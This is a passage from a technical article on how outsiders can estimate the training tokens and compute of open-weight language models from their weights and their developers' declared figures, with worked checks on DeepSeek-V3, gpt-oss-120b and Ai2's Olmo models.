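Accuracy also depends on how the model was trained. For the middle range, changing the batch size lowered accuracy from 86 to 82 percent. Adding mirror images of the training pictures, a common technique for small datasets, lowered it to 60 percent. The mirror images make the fine-tuned weights look as if they came from a larger dataset, even though no new pictures were added.

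Salama and colleagues estimated a quantity closer to unique tokens than to D. Their standard recipe for the middle range used 1,200 training steps whether the dataset had one image or fifty, so the amount of processing was roughly constant. Accuracy ranged from 78 to 87 percent on models saved after 300 to 1,400 steps, but they didn't try to predict the number of steps. They name estimating the size of a pretraining dataset as a possible future application, and say it would require much larger datasets and weight matrices.

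### Training settings and progress in small networks

To find out which parts of the training process leave marks on the weights, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 image classifiers with about 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. They chose the dataset, learning rate, batch size, optimizer and other settings at random, and saved 20 snapshots from each run. They then trained further networks (meta-classifiers) to predict settings from the finished weights. Most of the image classifiers had randomly chosen architectures, and the researchers used 10,000 of these to train the meta-classifiers and 3,000 to test them.

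The meta-classifiers could identify much about a network's training from a short run of consecutive weights. The initialization method was the easiest setting to identify. The optimizer left most of its traces in the bias weights, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. This is discouraging for large language models, many of which, including Llama 3 70B, have no bias weights.

Eilertsen and colleagues chose batch size at random from four values ranging from 32 to 256 images. They did not randomize the length of training, but stopped each run when the network stopped improving.

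In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) trained 250 copies each of two tiny network designs, with 2,160 and 1,376 weights, to recognize handwritten digits. They changed only the random seed between copies and saved the weights after every epoch. They then grouped all the checkpoints of one design by how close together their weights were. Every group contained checkpoints from only one network, because the copies stayed far apart throughout training.

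They then tried to put each network's checkpoints in order. Weights tend to change less from one epoch to the next as training goes on, so the distances between checkpoints give some indication of their order. This worked for about 70 percent of the epochs in one design and 36 percent in the other, where the weights kept moving late in training. The method cannot be used with only the final checkpoint, and even a perfect ordering would not show how many tokens the network processed between checkpoints.

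### Obstacles for large pretrained models

Estimating D this way for a large language model would require many comparable models whose D is known. Salama and colleagues needed up to 90 fine-tuned models for their main results, and Eilertsen and colleagues used 10,000 small networks. Ninety pretraining runs the size of Llama 3 8B's would take roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Training many small language models would take much less compute, but a predictor built on them would help only if the traces in the weights changed regularly with model size, which none of these three studies tested.

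A researcher could instead use published models with declared token counts, but there are few of them, and they differ in more than D. A Llama model and a Qwen model of the same size also differ in their training text, tokenizer, batch size and learning rate. With a dozen or so examples, the researcher couldn't tell which of these caused a difference in the weights.

The learning rate and weight decay are a particular problem because they affect the same quantities as the length of training. A run with a higher learning rate can move the weights the same distance in fewer steps. Stronger weight decay makes unused rows shrink faster, as a longer run would. Salama and colleagues could infer dataset size from the size of the weight change because they had fixed the rest of the recipe, but an outsider with only the weights doesn't know the recipe.

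Salama and colleagues also had the exact starting point for fine-tuning, since the original Stable Diffusion weights are public. Pretraining starts from random values that developers rarely publish, so even how far the weights have moved from their starting point is uncertain, except in special cases such as padding rows.

Post-training also changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the norms they measured reflect both pretraining and post-training, and that they can't separate the two. A chat model's post-training might use far fewer tokens than its pretraining, but with a different mix of text and different learning rates, and it comes last. As with loss, an outsider can avoid the problem only if the developer also released the base model.

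## Unique tokens and repeated epochs

Outsiders usually take D, the number of tokens processed, from a figure the developer published, but that figure may be U, the number of unique tokens in the corpus. Descriptions of a training corpus, such as the public summary of training content that the EU requires, often give a figure closer to U.

The two are linked by the number of epochs:

epochs = D / U = (context length × batch size × steps) / U

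With 4,096 sequences per batch and a context length of 4,096 tokens per training sequence, each step processes 16.8 million tokens, and 894,000 steps process 15 trillion. That total is one epoch if the corpus holds 15 trillion tokens, or three epochs if it holds 5 trillion.

A weights-only release doesn't include the batch size, the number of steps or the size of the corpus.

### Two meanings of "15 trillion tokens"

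Suppose two developers each release a dense model with 100 billion parameters and report training on "15 trillion tokens". The first developer is counting the tokens its model processed. The second is counting the tokens in its corpus, which it trained on for two epochs, so its model processed 30 trillion.

- First developer: 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Second developer: 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

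The second model took twice as much compute as the first, which puts it above the European threshold of 10^25 and the first below it. But the released files could have identical tensor shapes and configurations.

The error grows with the number of epochs. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Galactica's developers trained the 120-billion-parameter model for 4.25 epochs. Using the size of its corpus as D would underestimate its pretraining compute by a factor of 4.25.

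Researchers also sometimes conflate the number of unique tokens with the number processed in training. Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the training dataset and then estimate compute as 6ND, which is right only for a single epoch. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, similarly criticizes the Chinchilla formula for not distinguishing the examples a model has seen from the unique examples available.

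### How much repeated data is worth

An outsider could assume that every developer stopped after one epoch if repeating data were useless. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested whether repetition helps by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. One set of experiments fixed the compute and model size and varied how much of the text was unique. Runs with less unique data used a subset of the data in runs with more, and the data was reshuffled after every epoch.

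The largest models in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" had 8.7 billion parameters and were each trained on 178 billion tokens, counting repeats. The model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Among 4.2-billion-parameter models, scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly between repeated and unique data, up to about four epochs.

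They summarized the results in a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful:

effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

where r is the number of epochs after the first, and 15 is a rounded constant from their fit. Two epochs are worth 1.97 epochs of fresh data, four are worth 3.7 and sixteen are worth 10.5. However long the run, the total never exceeds 16.

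Moderate repetition is therefore very hard to detect from the loss. By the formula, reading a corpus of 15 trillion tokens twice is equivalent to reading 29.5 trillion fresh tokens. With the unrounded constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss would be only 0.0003 nats higher than after 30 trillion fresh tokens, and 0.013 nats lower than after a single pass over the corpus. Both differences are smaller than the 0.02-nat error that an outsider should allow for.

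Heavier repetition would bias the estimate, because solving the scaling law for D gives approximately the effective data. After sixteen epochs, the estimate would be about a third too low.

Corpus size doesn't give a useful upper bound on training compute. In an experiment with the corpus fixed at 100 million tokens, the model with the lowest loss used roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as a compute-optimal single pass, and about 7,000 times as much compute.

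### Revisions to the four-epoch result

The effective-data formula can't describe a loss that rises with repetition, which happens when a model overfits. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted all processed tokens in D, and added a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs times N / U, so it is larger for larger models and smaller corpora.

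They then trained the model that each formula recommends for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, the effective-data formula gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and their own formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The model based on their own formula predicted text best. All three runs used the same corpus and about the same compute, but the number of training tokens, counting repeats, ranged from 1.5 to 5 billion.

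Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size trained on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, was about

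2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

which is four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

The best number of epochs depends on the model's size and on whether the corpus grows with it. With the corpus fixed at 1 billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. Four epochs is therefore a reasonable summary of some experiments, but not a general limit.

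These results don't settle how repeating data affects large models. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70 percent. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing recommendations are suboptimal because they hold training settings fixed across scales.

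Studies also disagree about how overtraining affects the value of a repeated token. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits this value as a function of model size, tokens per parameter and the amount of repetition. Chai and Xiong point out that the value falls with tokens per parameter in this fit but rises in their own measurements. They attribute the difference to inverting a fitted scaling law, which magnifies small errors in loss. The same problem affects an outsider solving for D.

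If Chai and Xiong are right, heavily overtrained models tolerate the most repetition. Their formula gives about 16 epochs for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, but this is a large extrapolation because they tested only up to 300 tokens per parameter. At the least, a small model's good performance isn't evidence that its developer trained on the corpus only once.

### Mixtures with no single epoch count

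Developers rarely read a whole corpus evenly. They assign each source a share of the training tokens, often giving a small, high-quality source more than its size would warrant. The number of epochs is then different for each source:

epochs for a source = D × share of training tokens / size of the source

The table shows a hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens.

| Source | Size (trillions of tokens) | Share of training | Tokens processed (trillions) | Epochs |
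|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 20 | 80 percent | 12 | 0.6 |
| Code | 1 | 15 percent | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Books | 0.2 | 4 percent | 0.6 | 3 |
| Encyclopedias | 0.01 | 1 percent | 0.15 | 15 |

The developer could truthfully report 21.2 trillion tokens collected, 13.2 trillion distinct tokens used in training, or 15 trillion tokens processed, counting repeats. Only the last figure is the D in 6ND. Dividing it by the first gives 0.7 epochs and by the second gives 1.1, but neither matches the number of epochs for any of the four sources.

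Small-scale experiments show why a developer might choose such uneven numbers. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with a sample of about 10 billion tokens from a web crawl. Their runs repeated the Wikipedia text many times and never reached the end of the web sample. The best share of Wikipedia text shrank as the runs got longer, because a fixed share of a longer run repeats the text more times.

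This also makes it risky to infer one run's mixture from another's. Zhou and colleagues used a run one-sixteenth as long to predict the best share of web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, and they were off by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the sources by the same factor, so that the number of repeats matched, the error fell to 10 points. A developer therefore has reason to change the epochs per source from one model to the next, even within one model family.

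An outsider would struggle to detect mild repetition of training data. When Chai and Xiong drew half of a run's tokens from a subset that the model read twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte, or about 0.01 nats per token if a token averages 4 bytes. Reading the subset eight times raised the loss by 0.022 to 0.034 bits per byte.

### Whether memorization reveals repetition

Language models can reproduce some passages word for word, and they are more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared often in their training. Testing how much a model has memorized might therefore help estimate the number of epochs.

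One obstacle is that a model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount stored grew with the dataset until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

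At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, whether it trained on 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. An outsider who measured total capacity would therefore learn about the number of parameters, which the files already give. The rate also depends on the set-up. Similar experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

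Below the plateau, repetition affects how much a model stores. In one test, Morris and colleagues found that a model had reached only about 80 percent of its plateau on 4 million sequences and 55 percent on 8 million. By their stated settings, it had read these datasets roughly 500 and 250 times. They expected more epochs to bring it closer to the plateau. Unlike an outsider, they knew the exact training data.

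Real text is harder because a model that knows the language well can complete some passages without having memorized them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough deduplicated text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They also tried to identify training passages by their lower loss, but their fitted formula predicts that this works no better than chance above about 100 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on far more than that.

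A more direct test for repetition would compare a model's loss on text from its corpus with its loss on similar unseen text. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the gap between the two losses widened between 1 and 16 epochs, and faster for code than for books. But when they trained a model on each portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next, the gap nearly vanished, although the repetition had made the model worse. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out many repeats. An outsider would also need to know which texts were in the corpus.

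### Size, duplicates and epochs

Famous texts avoid that last difficulty, since nearly every large corpus contains them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used them to estimate parameter counts. He gave models short fragments of 37 works, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and measured how often they predicted the correct next word. Across 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the combined scores explained about 95 percent of the variation in log parameter count. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two.

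For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the method gave only lower bounds, which ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size.

An outsider with the weights already knows N and might try to run this method in reverse. A model that recites *Hamlet* better than its size predicts might have trained for longer. The trouble is that the number of times a model reads a passage is

copies in the corpus × epochs

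Training once on 1,000 copies of a passage exposes a model to it as often as training twice on 500 copies or four times on 250. Mixture weights also change the count, since a developer can repeat books more often than web pages. Deduplication doesn't remove the ambiguity between copies and epochs, because it is imperfect and works on whole documents. Morris and colleagues started from a carefully deduplicated web corpus and still found that 1 to 2 percent of 64-token sequences were duplicates.

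Model size also affects recall, because a larger model memorizes a passage after fewer repetitions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates model size from factual recall, cites earlier work in which the number of facts a model can store grew with both its parameters and its training epochs. Good recall can therefore come from a large model, a corpus with many duplicates or a long training run.

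Nikolić can isolate model size only by assuming that all the models were trained on the famous texts about equally often and that size matters more than training length. If training length varied widely among models of similar size, the method would track training length instead. The test's success is weak evidence that training length has little effect on the results, because recent developers have mostly chosen similar token counts.

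Obscure texts are hard to use for counting epochs. A work with one copy in the corpus is read exactly once per epoch, but an outsider can't confirm that the corpus contains an obscure work, or contains it only once. Nikolić also tested models on four obscure works and ranked the works by each model's accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.43, against 0.91 for the famous texts. Four works give only a noisy measure, but the lower correlation is what one would expect if each developer's corpus had picked up such texts more or less by chance.

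## Checking declared tokens against hardware and architecture

If a developer reports both its hardware use and its token count, outsiders can check whether the two figures are consistent, because the released files determine how many operations each token requires.

### Two ways to estimate the same compute

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations, as the formula 6ND does. Epoch AI gives a worked example using the translation model from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. That model needs about 310 million operations per token on the forward pass, or 930 million in training. Training used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, for a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

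The other way starts from the hardware. Each chip has a peak speed, the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The fraction of peak speed a run achieves is its utilization. Epoch AI used this method for iGPT-L, an image model that took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (a V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Its developer didn't report the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilization of 30 percent. Multiplying the chip time by the peak speed and utilization gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

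Both methods measure the same run, so

operations per token × D = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

An outsider can calculate the operations per token from the released files and look up the chip's peak speed, which its maker publishes. If the developer declares both the token count D and the GPU-hours, the outsider can solve for utilization and check whether it is realistic. If the developer declares only the GPU-hours, the outsider has to assume a utilization and solve for D.

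Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilization. The range it considers typical for large runs, 30 to 50 percent, is based on limited evidence. Only 22 of the models in its analysis of what drives training compute growth had utilization estimates, and utilization among those rose by about 10 percent a year.

### DeepSeek-V3

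DeepSeek declared both the token count and the GPU-hours for V3. Its 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens). Dividing by all 2.788 million GPU-hours gives 327 trillion operations per second for each Nvidia H800, which is 33 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion. Counting only the 2.664 million hours of pretraining, when the model processed those tokens, raises utilization to 35 percent. Both results are plausible.

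*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares two network designs and reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the declared number. The paper also reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token. A count from V3's released files gives the same number once it includes the necessary comparisons between tokens. This operation count is the only part of DeepSeek's account that an outsider can confirm without trusting the company.

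The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying this by the declared 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the declared 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated its GPU-hours from an average speed and its token count, in which case the two figures would agree even if the token count were wrong.

The result also depends on how one defines utilization:

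| Operations counted | Peak speed used | Utilization in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 16-bit | 35 percent |
| Matrices and necessary comparisons between tokens | 16-bit | 39 percent |
| Matrices and all comparisons between tokens | 16-bit | 44 percent |
| 6ND | 8-bit, slower version of the H800 | 23 percent |
| 6ND | 8-bit, faster version of the H800 | 17 percent |

The 8-bit rows matter because DeepSeek trained mostly in 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is higher. The 23 percent comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which responded to claims that DeepSeek had understated its costs. It assumed DeepSeek used the slower version of the chip, but Zhao and colleagues later identified the chip as the faster version.

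Some people doubted that V3 was trained with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because Llama 3 70B had used about twice the compute and did worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better architecture and found no evidence of underreporting. If anything, it thought the run had used a lot of GPU time for its compute, because utilization was low, which it attributed to the mixture-of-experts design. In each of 58 layers, the chips have to send every token's data to 8 experts, most of them on other chips. Over the whole run, that transfer alone comes to about 10^20 bytes, which would take the network 11 days. With the other transfers that training needs, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by overlapping communication with calculation and by limiting how many machines each token's experts could be spread across.

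An outsider who knew that V3 trained in 8 bits, but not its token count, might have assumed that the hardware ran at 30 to 50 percent of its 8-bit peak and estimated 26 to 43 trillion tokens, roughly two to three times the declared number.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Willison quotes imply 341 trillion operations per second per chip. If Meta used H100s, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H800, that is also 35 percent of peak.

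### gpt-oss-120b

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, OpenAI published GPU-hours but no token count. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" and puts the training run at 2.1 million H100-hours. The model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.13 billion are active. With a utilization of one third, the calculation goes as follows:

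- 2.1 million hours at the 16-bit peak speed would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- one third of that is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- each token takes 6 × 5.13 billion, or about 31 billion, operations
- dividing gives about 81 trillion tokens

That would be more than twice the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B and about 16,000 tokens per active parameter. The estimate changes a great deal with the assumptions:

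| Share of the hours spent on pretraining | Utilization | Pretraining tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 percent of 16-bit peak | 73 |
| All | one third of 16-bit peak | 81 |
| All | 50 percent of 16-bit peak | 121 |
| All | one third of 8-bit peak | 162 |
| Half | one third of 16-bit peak | 40 |
| One fifth | one third of 16-bit peak | 16 |

The last row would put gpt-oss-120b in line with most other large open models since 2024, with the remaining 1.7 million hours going to something else, most plausibly reinforcement learning. OpenAI lists the 2.1 million hours under the heading "Pretraining", which suggests that they cover pretraining alone. But it calls them the hours of "the training run", and *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions that post-training included a "high-compute RL stage". The released files don't show how OpenAI divided the hours.

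OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the release, took almost ten times fewer hours to train than the larger one. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens should have taken about 70 percent as many hours as the larger model. If the hardware ran at one third of its 16-bit peak, the smaller model's hours correspond to about 12 trillion tokens. Either OpenAI trained the larger model on about seven times as many tokens, or it spent hours on the larger model that it didn't spend on the smaller one, and we can't tell which from the parameter counts.

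Even if D was 81 trillion, the corpus could have been much smaller. OpenAI's phrase "trillions of tokens" describes the dataset, and about eight epochs on a 10-trillion-token corpus would add up to 81 trillion.

The compute estimate is more certain than the token estimate. At 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak, 2.1 million H100-hours amount to 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless of how OpenAI divided the hours, as long as utilization was similar throughout. If the hours cover only pretraining, reinforcement learning would add an unknown amount of compute.

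### A false pair of figures that passes

A realistic utilization shows that the declared tokens and GPU-hours are compatible, but both could still be false. The calculation uses only their ratio, so a developer could report half the true value of each without changing the utilization.

In the earlier example, the developer reported the size of its corpus, 15 trillion tokens, as D, although its 100-billion-parameter model had processed 30 trillion tokens. Training at 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak took 14.4 million GPU-hours.

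| | Tokens (trillions) | GPU-hours (millions) | Compute from 6ND (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 30 | 14.4 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 35 percent |
| Corpus size reported as D, true hours | 15 | 14.4 | 9 × 10^24 | 17 percent |
| Both figures halved | 15 | 7.2 | 9 × 10^24 | 35 percent |

The unintentional error in the second row looks suspicious because 17 percent is low for a dense model. The third row is deliberately false, but it passes the check and puts the model below the European threshold of 10^25.

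A developer could also misstate the token count alone, within limits. With DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, any declared count from about 13 to 21 trillion tokens would give utilization of 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak.

The check is better at exposing large errors. If an outsider counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones, the estimate would require the chips to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, or three times their 8-bit peak. That is impossible, so the mistake would be obvious.

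### Epoch AI's estimates and confidence grades

Epoch AI's database of AI models covers many that have less documentation than DeepSeek-V3. When a developer doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI may infer them from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its own TPU chips of the right generation. It then grades each entry by how far the true value could be from the recorded one, with 90 percent confidence:

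| Grade | Margin of error | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the figure, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | The number format is also missing, as for MedBERT, a medical language model |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware come from second-hand reports, as for GPT-4 |

A single grade covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. It describes how much Epoch AI had to assume, not whether the developer told the truth. Epoch AI grades a value Confident when the developer reports it directly, so the false pair above would get the best grade unless Epoch AI had another reason to doubt it.

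If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model in question. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To allow for improvements in training methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

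Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10^25. For Qwen2.5-72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 against a true value of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

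Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works poorly for recent open models. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation to answer each question and their scores may relate differently to training compute. That excludes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI also describes as a reasoning model. The method also tends to overestimate compute for models newer than those used to fit its curves, because developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute.

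Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for some models. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from around mid-2025, had 33 entries. The list included o1, without a figure, because Epoch AI reasoned that OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips to train at that scale. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. The charts in its *Data on AI Models* show only models that have estimates, so they leave out developers that publish too little.

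### Disclosure in 2026

Open-weight developers still differ widely in what they report. Among the 2026 releases, Trinity Large has a published token count, so an outsider needs only its GPU-hours to run the check. Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B had no published token count when Zhang and colleagues studied them in November 2026, and Qwen3.8 also had no technical report.

Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 is weak evidence of Qwen3.8's token count, even if the company trained both models on the same text. Qwen3's vocabulary had about 151,000 entries and Qwen3.8's has about 248,000, so the two tokenizers would split that text into different numbers of tokens.

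*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* is an example of much fuller reporting. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents a model that its developers trained on Nvidia H200 chips, and lists the GPU-hours for each stage behind the released weights:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Warming up the embeddings | 139 |
| Main phase of continued pretraining, labelled 974B | about 25,147 |
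| Final phase of continued pretraining | about 4,988 |
| Training on sequences of 128K tokens | 4,977 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | about 17,205 |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 |
| Converting the weights to 8 bits | 8 |

The developers also report utilization and explain what their hours include. The figure for long sequences covers the time the cluster spent starting up and recovering from faults. If 974B means 974 billion tokens, each chip processed about 10,800 tokens per second in the main phase, and anyone with the configuration file could check that speed against the architecture. The list excludes discarded runs, retries and ablations. It also excludes the compute used to train the existing model from which the developers continued pretraining.

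## Failed runs, ablations and other development compute

Discarded runs, retries and ablations, which the Indic model's list leaves out, are all development compute, meaning compute that a developer spends outside the final run. It includes:

- ablations, such as those that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes on multi-token prediction, on spreading tokens evenly among the experts, and on 8-bit training
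- scaling-law experiments, in which a developer trains small models to predict how a large one will perform and then discards them
- tuning, or trial runs that compare learning rates, data mixtures and other settings
- runs that crash, or that the developer abandons
- the steps a run loses when the developer restarts it from an earlier checkpoint

Whether a run counts as development compute depends on what the developer does with the result. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' data and code, ran one fine-tuning stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice with different learning rates and merged the two results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Both count towards the final run because both contributed to the released weights. If Ai2 had kept only the better one, the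 other's 9,000 GPU-hours would have been development compute.

### Why the weights can't show it

The argument has three premises:

1. The released weights depend only on the starting values and the updates made during the final run.
2. An experiment outside that run can therefore affect the weights only through the choices the developer makes for the final run, such as its architecture, data and learning rate.
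3. A developer can arrive at the same choices after many experiments, a few or none.

If all three hold, any set of weights is compatible with any amount of development compute.

The first premise describes how training works, since each step calculates new weights from the old ones, a batch of text and the settings. The second needs a qualification, because a developer can also train on text written by an experimental model, and the experiment then contributes data as well as knowledge.

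The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one developer runs 800 experiments, then trains a model and publishes its settings, data and random seed. A second developer copies everything and trains once. If their software and chips do the arithmetic in the same order, their files will be identical. In practice the files would differ slightly, but so would the files from two runs by the same developer. Real developers rarely copy this exactly, but they do run fewer experiments by learning from others. Denain and Wu mention that they can read publications, hear rumours, study a competitor's model, or find out that something is possible.

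An unusual architecture is not reliable evidence that a model's own development included extensive testing. DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention probably took many experiments, but DeepSeek says it had already validated the design in its previous model, V2. Anyone who copies the design now gets the same tensor shapes without running those experiments.

### Restarts from an earlier checkpoint

A restarted run looks like an exception, because the lost steps belonged to the same run that produced the released weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with DeepSeek-V3's architecture on batches of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The loss rises suddenly at step 120,000, and the developer goes back to the checkpoint from step 110,000. The 10,000 lost steps processed 629 billion tokens and took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

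Loading the checkpoint restores all the weights to their earlier values, and training continues from there. The padding rows return to their earlier size, so even an outsider who could estimate the step count from how much weight decay had shrunk them would count only the steps the developer kept. The optimizer's step counter also goes back to 110,000, so the lost steps would be missing even from a release that included the optimizer state.

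The developer may also change the run before restarting it, for example by lowering the learning rate or skipping a bad batch. This affects the final weights, but they would be the same if the developer had planned the change from the start. They would also be the same whether the run had failed at step 111,000 or step 150,000.

DeepSeek says it never had to roll back V3's training, and the released files can't confirm or refute this. Comparing declared tokens with GPU-hours wouldn't help much either, because if the declared hours included the 10,000 lost steps in the example, a true utilization of 35 percent would appear as just under 34 percent.

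### Published figures

Ai2 has published the most detailed accounts of development compute. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na et al., 2025) covers OLMo models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Ai2's 813 development runs took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about half the 913 megawatt-hours used by the final runs. The final-run total includes six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would raise the ratio of development to final-run electricity from 0.50 to 0.66.

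The 2026 account covers Olmo 3, which comes in two sizes, each with one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before answering. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours:

| Stage | All GPU-hours (thousands) | Final runs (thousands) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68.5 percent |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 62 | 97.5 percent |
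| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300 | 21 | 92.9 percent |
| Preference training | 67 | 2 | 97.1 percent |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 115 | 91.8 percent |
| Total | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82.2 percent |

Mid-training is a short stage on carefully chosen text after the main pretraining. Ai2 used about 40 times as many GPU-hours on this stage as the final runs needed, mostly to compare data mixtures. The table excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that Ai2 used to generate synthetic data on a different kind of chip.

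Development's share of total compute has risen by more than Morrison and colleagues say. They describe a rise from about 50 percent in their earlier paper to 82 percent, but that paper found that development used half as much electricity as the final runs, or a third of the total. In GPU-hours, development's share was about 41 percent. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

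Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 6 trillion tokens took 1.05 million GPU-hours and, by the 6ND formula, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Ai2 had used its chips as efficiently in every other run, the 8.34 million GPU-hours across all runs would come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. The true figure is probably lower, because the chips that update the model during reinforcement learning sat idle about three quarters of the time.

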